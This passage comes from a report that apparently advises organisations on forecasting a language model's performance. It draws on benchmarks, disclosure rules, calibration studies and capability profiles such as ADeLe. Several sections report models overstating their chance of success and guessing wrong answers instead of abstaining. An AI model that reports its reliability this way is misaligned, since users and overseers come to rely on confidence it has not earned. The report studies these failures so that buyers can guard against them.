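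Sometimes a score reflects more than one model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that a widely used index scores Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol as deployed systems with fallbacks, which take over when the main model doesn't answer. A firm that connects to either model without its fallback is using a different system from the one the index scored.

Prompts and answer formats also affect results. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's answers, and 81.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on exact matching. If a model finds the right total on an invoice but writes "1,200 euros" where the answer key has "1200.00", the scoring program may count this as an error. The difference would not matter to an accountant reading the output, but it would matter to a firm that feeds the output straight into payment software. The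 buyer therefore needs to know the prompt and the scoring rule as well as the score, but only two of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index published the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests.

### Scores on paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than most benchmarks to answering a buyer's question. It tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measured how often the agent's work was at least as good as the human professional's. The agent had to deliver a whole piece of work to a professional standard, so buyers can avoid much of the guesswork about whether skill at exam questions carries over to work.

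When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. By then, a firm that had ruled out agents for freelance work because of the first result would have been relying on a figure that was too low by a factor of 16. A buyer also needs the result for the exact version on offer, not just a recent one, because three other recent models in Anthropic's table scored between 17.9% and 21.3%.

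Even with a current score on realistic work, a buyer can't tell whether a model suits their own tasks. An architect's office can't learn from an average of 41.3% whether the model succeeded at drawing plans or at editing videos. Freelance projects also come with briefs written for outsiders, while much office work depends on unwritten knowledge that colleagues share. And the average doesn't show how easy the failures are to spot. A model that fails on 59% of projects may still save money if a manager can reject bad results at a glance, but it won't if finding the faults takes as long as doing the work.

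### Model cards and the Transparency Index

Developers usually describe a new model in a document called a model card or system card. A typical card summarises the training, lists known risks and the measures against them, and reports benchmark scores. A buyer can learn from a good card what the developer looked for and what it found. But a card may omit a weakness because nobody tested for it or because the developer chose not to publish the result.

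The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose. For the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues judged 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled disagreements by discussion and gave the companies a chance to respond.

The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and design. Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, but only four published results of pre-release risk tests when the model came out. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because good capability scores help to sell a model, whereas reporting risks could invite lawsuits. If so, information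 missing from a card is more likely to be unfavorable than favorable.

The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. The models they assessed, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, are also old by December 2026 standards, and developers may have changed their practices since. The index also doesn't measure quality. It includes points for disclosing energy use and whistleblower policies, which don't help predict whether a model can summarise a contract.

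Three of the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) took the top three places. The fourth, Amazon, scored 39. Wan and colleagues think business customers give these companies more reason to be open, because a firm that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks. This is mildly encouraging for buyers because it suggests vendors will answer questions when enough customers ask.

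Published weights don't make up for missing documents. Mozilla examined 16 notable models with downloadable weights, and none came with a full account of how its training data was put together. Anyone who downloads one of these models can run it privately and test it at will, but can't check whether the training data included questions from the benchmarks used to score it.

### What the law makes vendors provide

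The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to give documentation to "downstream providers", the firms that build those models into their own AI systems. The Act's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can be built into, the rules on acceptable use, the release date, and how the model works with other hardware and software.

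These items help a firm avoid an obvious mismatch and build a working connection, but none of them measures how well the model does the listed tasks. The list may include "customer service" whether the model handles 70% or 99% of a buyer's letters correctly. An office that subscribes to a finished product instead of building one is not a downstream provider, so it has to take its questions to the product's vendor.

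Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. In ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories promise to keep their model documentation up to date and to provide relevant information to downstream providers. The accompanying form marks each item as meant for downstream providers, the EU's AI Office or national authorities, so some of what a developer writes down never reaches its customers. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a wider shift toward private disclosure in voluntary commitments and recent laws.

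The duties began on 2 August 2025. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) gives a timetable under which the AI Office could enforce them from August 2026 for new models, but only from August 2027 for those already on the market. In December 2026, a buyer's practical leverage therefore depends on the model's age.

American federal agencies work from a list of questions to ask. In a memo of 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House told agencies to request four things from anyone selling them a language model:

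- the acceptable use policy
- model, system or data cards
- guides and other resources for users
- a way for users to report bad outputs

An agency that needs more information can request optional items, including the instructions that the vendor builds into the product, changes that a reseller has made to the model, and accuracy on ambiguous questions compared with straightforward ones. The accuracy comparison is especially useful for predicting performance, because it splits an average into parts that the agency can match to its own work.

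The memo's purpose, however, is to check that models are truthful and politically neutral, as a July 2025 executive order requires. An agency can use the answers to compare offers more generally only if its invitation to bid includes suitable criteria. The memo also warns that resellers often know less than the developer, and it advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as weights. Lacking the weights makes it only slightly harder for an agency to predict a model's performance. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the Office extends it.

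In a newer contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, the government reserves the right to run its own automated assessments of a model, including for truthfulness and safety, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The vendor must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. It must also report, within seven days, any material change that makes the outputs materially worse. The clause had an effective date of 19 October 2026 and covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Formal rulemaking is still to come, so the wording may change.

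The right to test the model is probably more useful to an agency than any of the documents. A promise of reasonable efforts covers only the vendor's conduct, so the vendor could keep it even if the model performed badly on that agency's forms.

### What the developer does not know

Even if every developer were as open as IBM, buyers couldn't tell from the disclosures how well a model would do their own task. A buyer of one of IBM's Granite models can find out where the training data came from, how much computing the training took and that an 8-billion-weight version cost about $10 million to build. These facts don't show whether the model will read the buyer's invoices correctly, and IBM doesn't know either because it has never seen the invoices.

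Even a developer that withholds nothing can disclose only what it knows. It learns what a model does well mostly by testing, and it can test only a small part of what customers will ask for. It also may not hear how the model performed for customers. Wan and colleagues report that IBM and Writer say they lack information from the firms that deploy their models about how much those firms use them and for what. GSA's seven-day rule has the same limit, because a vendor can't report a decline it hasn't noticed. For example, an update might make a model worse at one agency's forms while leaving the vendor's overall scores unchanged.

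The questions a buyer might send to a vendor therefore differ in whether anyone could answer them:

| Buyer's question | Can the developer answer it? | Use to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate was the model on each type of case in your tests? | Yes, if it kept results by type | Recalculating the average for its own mix |
| Which prompt, tools and effort level produced each score? | Yes | Checking that the score applies to the product on offer |
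| How many of the test questions were in the training data? | Roughly, by searching the data | Deciding how far to discount the score |
| What failures have other customers reported? | In part | Choosing what to test first |
| How accurate will the model be on our documents? | Not without testing them | Deciding whether to buy |
| Which of next month's cases will it get wrong? | No | Deciding which cases to give to a person |

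The last two questions matter most, but no disclosure rule can produce the answers. Answers to the first four would still help a buyer considerably. In the customer letters example, accuracy figures for each type of letter would have let the buyer reject the model without a trial, provided the buyer's letters of each type resembled the vendor's.

Disclosure can also greatly reduce the work a trial takes. Suppose a model struggles with letters about inheritance, which make up 5% of a bank's post. The bank would have to go through about 2,000 randomly chosen letters to collect 100 of them. If the vendor has already reported the weakness, the bank can search for inheritance letters and check only those. The vendor has to find the weakness only once, and reporting it saves work for every customer who would otherwise have had to discover it.

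Developers have some good reasons to withhold details of their tests and training data. Publishing every test question lets outsiders repeat the test, but the next model may train on the questions once they are online. Details of the training data can expose a developer to copyright claims or help its competitors. These reasons apply much less to publishing accuracy for each type of case, with a description of the type and a few sample questions. Developers can keep most of the test private and give an independent tester access to confirm the figures. Some researchers also label each question with the abilities it requires, which makes it easier to apply the results to a task the test didn't cover.

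## Whether people, or the model itself, can say where it will fail

No vendor can tell a buyer which of next month's cases a model will get wrong, but the buyer can make a forecast with little effort. They can try a few questions and judge from the answers what else the model can do, or ask the model how likely it is to succeed.

### What people infer from a few answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the step from answers a person has seen to expectations about other questions the human generalisation function. After someone sees model f answer question x′, the function b(x | x′, f) gives that person's estimate of the chance that f will answer question x correctly. People then use the model on the questions where their estimate is high enough, so its accuracy in use is

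accuracy in use = sum over all questions x of h(x | f) × t(x),

where h(x | f) is the share of the work that question x makes up, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. This is a weighted average like a benchmark score, except that the weights depend on what people think the model can do.

A better model can therefore do worse in use. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, a weak model can do only arithmetic, while a stronger one can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The user works out the weak model's limits and gives it only the arithmetic questions, and it gets all 100 right. The user sees the stronger model succeed at multivariable calculus, assumes it can do single-variable calculus too, and gives it all 300 questions. It gets 200 right and 100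 wrong, so accuracy on the questions asked is 67% rather than 100%. The stronger model still gives more correct answers, so the user is worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

To measure how people generalise, the researchers ran an online survey with questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, they didn't change it, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs likely to change people's estimates. The researchers collected 18,972 examples and used them to train BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would.

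BERT predicted people's inferences with an AUROC of 0.81. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People's inferences therefore follow a pattern that a program can learn, but language models often don't fail according to that pattern. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked the positions of players who swapped places in a football team. People who saw its answer became more confident that it would solve an almost identical problem, but it failed.

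Vafa and colleagues then compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the results of eight models. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the person's belief, each case scores

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b).

The number α is the weight given to trusting a wrong answer relative to missing a right one. Someone with a given α should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1.

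| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best when errors mattered little and worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. However, the reversal is small and rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. Scores of 0.38 to 0.39 mean that, for every model, people gave those answers on average a little over a 60% chance of being right. For a careful buyer, that is a bigger problem than the one-point difference between models. People also formed each belief after seeing only one answer, while a buyer might try dozens.

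Zhou and colleagues found in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024) that models did better on questions people considered easy, but that the larger, more heavily trained models still had no range of easy questions that users could count on them to answer correctly. Those models also gave plausible wrong answers where earlier ones had often avoided answering, and people checking the answers often missed errors on difficult questions.

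The models in both studies are long out of date, and users may since have learned more about how models fail. Humanity's First Exam suggests that how hard people find a question is still an unreliable guide to how hard a model will find it, since current models tended to do worse on the kinds of question that people did better on. But it compared people's scores with models' scores and didn't ask anyone to predict how a model would do, so it doesn't replicate either study.

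### What a model's stated confidence is worth

Forecasts are well calibrated when their probabilities match observed frequencies, so that cases given an 80% chance succeed about 80% of the time. A poorly calibrated forecast can still be useful. Suppose a model succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks, and its stated confidence is 95% on each success and 85% on each failure. Those figures imply 91 successes, 31 too many. But its AUROC is 1, because every success has a higher confidence than every failure, and a buyer who discovered the pattern could give the model only the tasks above 90%. If its stated confidence were 60% on every task, it would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the buyer choose between tasks.

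In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of success before each of 1,140 short programming tasks. The prompt included a warning that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. They turned off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast.

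Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Among the GPT and Llama models, neither overconfidence nor AUROC, which measures this ranking ability, showed a trend with general capability. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and had higher AUROCs, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several non-Claude models.

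The researchers then offered the models a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. A model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. Each task had a 50% chance of being one the model could do, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while predicting every result correctly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The models could see the results of their earlier contracts.

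By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts offered, and its profits rose. It had become more selective, using a ranking of the tasks that was already better than chance and had not improved. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made roughly no profit. Every model continued to forecast success more than half the time, despite having failed half the time. The models' decisions were approximately rational given those forecasts, so their poor decisions came mainly from overestimating their chances of success.

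A longer test used 499 software repairs, each requiring many steps. The researchers asked ten models for a new forecast after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others. A firm that plans to stop an agent when its confidence drops may therefore find that confidence rarely drops when a task is going wrong.

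In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models on 100 harder software tasks. One copy of each model did the work, and a second copy predicted the result, either from the task alone or after reviewing the finished work.

| Model | Actual success rate | Forecast after review | AUROC before the work | AUROC after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
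| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Reviewing the finished work seems to have made the ranking slightly worse, possibly because a plausible-looking solution reassured the reviewer, but the differences could be due to chance with only 100 tasks. Even the best ranking would help a buyer only modestly. If the confidence scores for successes and failures formed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.64 would mean that the model succeeded on about 42% of the tasks in the top fifth by confidence, compared with 27% of all tasks.

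Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, reduced overconfidence. Across the three models, the share of failed tasks that were given at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. The cost of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new prompt lowered the forecasts for successes and failures about equally, so the buyer could do as well by adjusting the original forecasts to match past results.

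Asking several models for a forecast doesn't guard against error if they all overestimate the chance of success. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, and only 13% of those agreements were correct.

Calibration varies widely among other recent models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence for almost every answer. On the standard version of the test, those answers averaged 98.5% confidence, but only 83% were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same version. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the larger model in each generation was consistently better calibrated than the smaller one, but that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under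 Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model on proof tasks but had a calibration error of 0.27, more than twice that of GPT-5.2. A buyer therefore can't infer a model's calibration from its accuracy or release date.

Even a good ranking of tasks may not identify failures that occur on only some attempts at the same task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two small agents on simulated household tasks. Their confidence in the first few steps separated the tasks they usually completed from those they usually failed, with an AUROC of about 0.83. But when an agent tried the same task several times, its confidence at the start did not predict which attempts would succeed, with AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.40. If larger models behave similarly, stated confidence could help a firm decide which kinds of invoice to give a model, but it could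 not identify the one time in six that the model misreads a particular invoice.

### Whether a model can rate its fitness for a job

A buyer may also want to describe a whole job to a model and ask whether it would do the job well. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tried this with tables of data. In 316 tasks from 31 datasets, four models had to predict one column from the others, for example whether a diabetic patient would return to hospital within 30 days. "Zero-shot" means that the models received no solved examples.

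The researchers gave each model a description of the task and asked it to predict its own score or to rate its confidence on a scale. For the three smaller models, these ratings were essentially unrelated to the results. GPT-4o's ratings were somewhat related to its results, but other signals predicted them better.

Experience with similar tasks was also a poor guide. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's scores was between datasets; the rest was between tasks on the same dataset. A bank that finds a model good at predicting one fact from its customer records has therefore learned little about how well it will predict another. Part of the reason is that some facts are hard for any method to predict. When Ren and colleagues divided each score by that of a conventional program trained on the data, the share of variation between datasets rose to 53%. The models were therefore better at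 some subjects than others, relative to the difficulty of the task, but a buyer needs to know how good the predictions themselves will be.

The best signal came from the predictions themselves. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gives for case i, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities, their spread is the standard deviation

s = square root of the average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

The spread s is close to zero when a model gives all the cases nearly the same probability, as models often do when they can't tell the cases apart. It is close to its maximum of 0.5 when half the probabilities are near 0 and half are near 1. Across the 31 main tasks, the spread accounted for 61% of the variation in GPT-4o's scores and 27% in Llama 3.1 8B's. For GPT-4o mini, the average AUROC was 0.72 over all 316 tasks, but 0.84 over those with a spread of at least 0.4.

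A buyer can calculate the spread of a model's probabilities without knowing the right answers. A lender could run a few hundred old applications through a model and decide against using it if every applicant received a risk of about 60%. A wide spread is less conclusive, because a model's confident predictions can be wrong, and some tasks in the study didn't fit the pattern. The method also requires numerical probabilities from the model, which not every vendor provides. Ren and colleagues recommend it for choosing which tasks to investigate, not as a substitute for testing on cases with known outcomes.

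On individual cases, predictions near 0 or 1 tended to be more accurate than those in the middle, even when the probabilities were badly calibrated. The model's confidence was more informative on tasks it already did well than on tasks it did badly, where a buyer would most need a warning.

### How often models guess

A model can also signal likely failure by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from a firm that compares AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined:

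hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The denominator excludes every correct answer. A rate of 59% therefore means that, of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% and a partial answer or none to the other 41%.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59% at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), while Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Argon a rate of 4%. The rate can also change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier edition of the test.

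A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current list, 8%. A model that knows a lot can also guess often. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that in April 2026 GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. A buyer therefore needs both the accuracy and the hallucination rate. The table combines two of the current rates with invented accuracies and ignores partial answers.

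| Per 100 questions | Hallucination rate of 59% | Hallucination rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 50 |
| Wrong | 17.7 | 2 |
| Unanswered | 12.3 | 48 |
| Share of attempted answers that are correct | 80% | 96% |

The model that guesses more gives 20 more correct answers and 15.7 more wrong ones. It is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 1.3 times the benefit of a right one. This model would rank first on the test's overall score, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight by subtracting the wrong from the right. The other model is better for a law firm that would rather look up a missing fact than find a false one in a court filing.

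These figures are for factual recall. They don't show how often a model will invent a total when it can't read an invoice.

### When a forecast is good enough to act on

A buyer can skip checking a result if the expected loss from an error is lower than the cost of the check. If p is the chance that the result is right, the condition is

(1 − p) × cost of an error < cost of a check.

Suppose a check costs $2 and always finds the error, while an uncorrected error costs $40. The buyer should skip the check only if the answer's chance of being correct is above 95%. A buyer who relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence of 98.5% would skip it, expecting to lose $0.60 per case on average. At the model's actual accuracy of 83%, the average loss would be about $6.80, more than three times the cost of checking.

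So stated confidence can replace a check only after the buyer has compared it with results on its own cases. About 100 cases with known answers would reveal a gap as large as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The buyer can then correct the probabilities, but this doesn't improve how they rank the cases. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, the corrected forecasts will all be close to the average success rate, and the buyer will have to check either everything or nothing. A separate predictor trained on the model's past results, or one that reads the model's activations, may rank the cases better.

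Less reliable forecasts are adequate when a mistake does little harm. A manager can use intuition to decide which of ten possible jobs to try first, because a bad choice wastes only a short trial. Someone who reads every draft before sending it can also rely on intuition, provided the errors are easy to see. A firm that has time to check only a tenth of its cases can use the model's stated confidence to choose most of the cases it checks, starting with the least confident. If that ranking is no better than chance, the firm will find about as many errors as it would by checking cases at random.

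## Matching a model's capability profile to the demands of a job

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses a comparison with high jumping to explain why average scores predict so little. A high jumper who has cleared the bar on 85% of attempts may have jumped mostly low bars. It is more useful to know that the athlete can clear two metres and no more, because a coach can then predict the result at any height. Similarly, a buyer who knew how demanding a case a model could handle, and how demanding the buyer's own cases were, could forecast the model's results on cases that nobody had tried.

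Most jobs require a minimum level of several abilities. Answering a customer's letter may take some knowledge of the law, a little arithmetic and a sense of what the writer wants. The method therefore needs a capability profile, which is a set of estimated ability levels, one for each kind of demand a task can make. It also needs each task to be rated on the same scales.

### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

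The largest system of this kind is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Some of the same researchers had found that larger models have no safe range of easy questions. ADeLe has 18 rubrics, each for rating how much a question demands in one respect. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to complete it, both of which can make a question harder without requiring more skill.

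Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, on a scale that is meant to be logarithmic. A sample of 1,000 people should be almost certain to include someone who gets a level 3 question right, as should a sample of 10,000 at level 4. One mathematical olympiad problem about polynomials and perfect squares is rated 5 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

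GPT-4o applied the 18 rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues run the model on these items and keep only those on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level of that demand, and define its ability as the level at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with an ability of 4 fails half the time at level 4, so it isn't reliable at that level.

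A model's ability, unlike its average score, shouldn't change when the mix of test items changes. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, answered 62% of the items that mainly tested knowledge of the natural sciences, and its ability on that scale was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the test's 699 hardest items would lower the model's score to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

The curve also explains some sudden drops in performance. In the supplement to the 2026 *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues discuss a DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights that scored 61.8% on the easy half of a mathematics benchmark and 13.3% on the hard half. Most of the easy problems were at about level 3 for reasoning and most of the hard ones at level 4. The model's ability was close to those levels, where the curve is steepest. A much stronger or weaker model might lose less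 than 10 points. A buyer can likewise expect a small increase in a job's difficulty to matter most when the job is already near the model's limit.

### Forecasting success from demand levels

To make exact forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, called an assessor, which estimates the model's chance of success on a given item. The assessor uses the item's 19 ratings but not its text. It is a random forest, which combines the forecasts of many decision trees, and it takes four seconds to train once the ratings exist.

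The researchers compared it with two assessors that use the text of the question. One is a small Llama model they trained to predict success, which took 300 hours of computing for each model it assessed. The other uses ready-made lists of numbers that represent the question's words. In the *Nature* supplement, Zhou and colleagues added a much simpler assessor, trained only on GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty from 1 to 5.

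They tested the assessors on new items from familiar tasks, on tasks withheld from training, and on benchmarks withheld from training. The table gives the AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets. This error is the average gap between the forecast chance of success and the actual success rate among items with similar forecasts.

| What the assessor uses | Familiar tasks | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
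|---|---|---|---|
| 19 demand numbers | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Question text, with a trained Llama model | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |
| Numbers representing the question's words | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 (under 0.01) | 0.70 (0.04) | 0.70 (0.09) |

These are averages over 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. The first three rows come from the 2025 preprint. The AUROCs for the demand numbers are nearly the same in the *Nature* version (0.838, 0.811 and 0.747) as in the preprint (0.839, 0.810 and 0.747).

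*ADeLe*, Microsoft's popular web page about the research, is less careful and says that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure seems to be the method's AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. An AUROC is not the share of forecasts that turn out right, and on withheld benchmarks it was only 0.83 for GPT-4o.

A buyer's own job is usually most like a withheld benchmark, so the average AUROC of 0.75 is the most relevant one. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of a firm's cases, and the forecasts for successes and failures form two bell curves of equal width. If the firm checked the 20% of its cases with the lowest forecasts, it would find about 40% of the failures at an AUROC of 0.75 and about 49% at 0.84. Checking a random 20% of cases would find 20% of the failures.

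The calibration error matters when a buyer wants to predict the model's success rate on a whole job. The buyer can estimate that rate by averaging the forecasts over a few hundred sample cases from their own mix, without knowing the right answers. An error of 0.04 suggests that the estimate would typically be off by only a few percentage points. But that figure is an average over many tasks, and the estimate for one unusual job could be much worse.

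Models that reason at length before answering were harder to predict on unfamiliar material. The AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on withheld benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Today's leading models are more like o1 than GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions mainly to the test items, because few are very hard and many combinations of demands are missing. They expect a broader set of items to close much of the gap.

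Much of the predictive power also comes from simple features. An assessor that used only an item's unusualness, length and unguessability reached 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on withheld benchmarks. The single difficulty rating reached 0.70 on withheld benchmarks, 0.05 below the full set of demands. A buyer with little time could therefore start by asking a language model to rate the difficulty of the buyer's cases. The full set gives better calibration and, unlike a single rating, some indication of why a case is hard.

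### How far to trust the ratings

Having a language model rate the difficulty of items that test language models may seem circular. Prunty and colleagues, who also do this, reply that the model only applies a rubric, and that the judgement came from the human experts who wrote it. They accept that this only partly answers the objection.

Zhou and colleagues offer some evidence that the choice of rater matters little, provided the rater is reasonably capable. Five people rated a sample of the items and then settled on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86, on an index where 0.7 counts as good. When a different model, DeepSeek-V3, did the rating, the average AUROCs changed by less than 0.01. GPT-4o remained the easiest model to predict on familiar tasks, so its high AUROC there did not come from rating its own test. With ratings from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, however,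 the AUROC on withheld benchmarks fell to 0.71.

Agreement between people's and models' ratings shows that they apply the rubrics in the same way, but the ratings may not match what is difficult for models, which can differ sharply from what is difficult for people. A profile avoids part of this problem because it measures each ability separately, so it can show that a model is strong in logic and weak in spatial reasoning. It requires only that success becomes less likely as the level of demand rises on any one scale. This was true of every scale except spatial reasoning, which few of the items required. A firm that wants a model to plan warehouse layouts should therefore give little weight to the model's ADeLe profile.

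Another problem is that hard questions tend to be hard in several ways at once. Ratings for abstraction, for example, correlate above 0.8 with ratings on two other scales. If nearly every item that requires a lot of abstraction also requires a lot of logic, a failure could be due to either. Keeping only the items on which one demand is highest reduces this ambiguity, but another demand may be just as high or only one level lower. Zhou and colleagues argue that the scales are still distinct, because some items are high on one and low on another, and recommend adding more items that test mainly one ability.

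The lack of very hard items is a more serious problem for current models. Some abilities in the study are above 5, where the scale has no separate levels, so they depend on the shape of the fitted curve. The researchers anchored that curve by assuming that success falls to zero at level 20. All 15 models, from the very weak Babbage-002 to o1, are now old. A stronger model would fail fewer items, leaving less evidence of where its limits are. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics to divide the items now at level 5 and above into levels from 5 to 10.

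### Combining several demands

Knowing a model's profile and a task's demands still leaves the question of how to weigh them together, because a model may have more than enough of one ability and too little of another. Sometimes a strength can make up for a weakness, as when a person with a poor memory keeps careful notes. In other cases the weakest ability sets the limit, as when a person with excellent spatial reasoning can't drive because they don't know how to work the pedals.

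Prunty and colleagues build this choice into a formula. For each demand, they calculate a margin:

margin = c − λD,

where c is the model's capability on a logarithmic scale, D is the demand level and λ is a slope, which they set to 1. A positive margin means that the model has more than the task requires. If the task makes no demand on a capability, that capability drops out. The margins m then combine into one number:

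pooled margin = −(1/τ) × log(average of exp(−τm) over the task's demands).

The setting τ controls how much the weakest capability counts. As τ approaches zero, the formula becomes a plain average, so strengths offset weaknesses. As τ grows, the result approaches the smallest margin. The chance of success is then

1 / (1 + exp(−(α + pooled margin))),

where the intercept α raises or lowers the chance on every task.

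Suppose replying to a complaint requires language at level 2 and planning at level 3. A model has capabilities of 3.5 in language and 2.0 in planning, and α is 0. The margins are 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 and 2.0 − 3 = −1.0. Their average is 0.25, which gives a 56% chance of success. If only the smallest margin counts, the chance is 27%. Prunty and colleagues use τ = 1, which gives 40%.

The choice of rule also affects which model a buyer should prefer. The table adds two alternative models, each better by one level in a single capability.

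| | Averaging | τ = 1 | Weakest capability only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56% | 40% | 27% |
| Better at language | 68% | 42% | 27% |
| Better at planning | 68% | 62% | 50% |

The two improvements are worth the same under averaging, but under the other rules a buyer should pay for better planning and pay almost nothing for better language.

Results from real models give mild support to an intermediate rule such as τ = 1. Zhou and colleagues forecast success directly from abilities and demands, without training an assessor. They turned the gap between ability and demand on each scale into a chance of success, then combined the chances with several kinds of average. The best AUROC, 0.76, came from a rule under which weak abilities counted for more than in a plain average but did not decide the result alone. The alternatives reached 0.74, and calibration was poor under every rule.

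### Working out capabilities from test results

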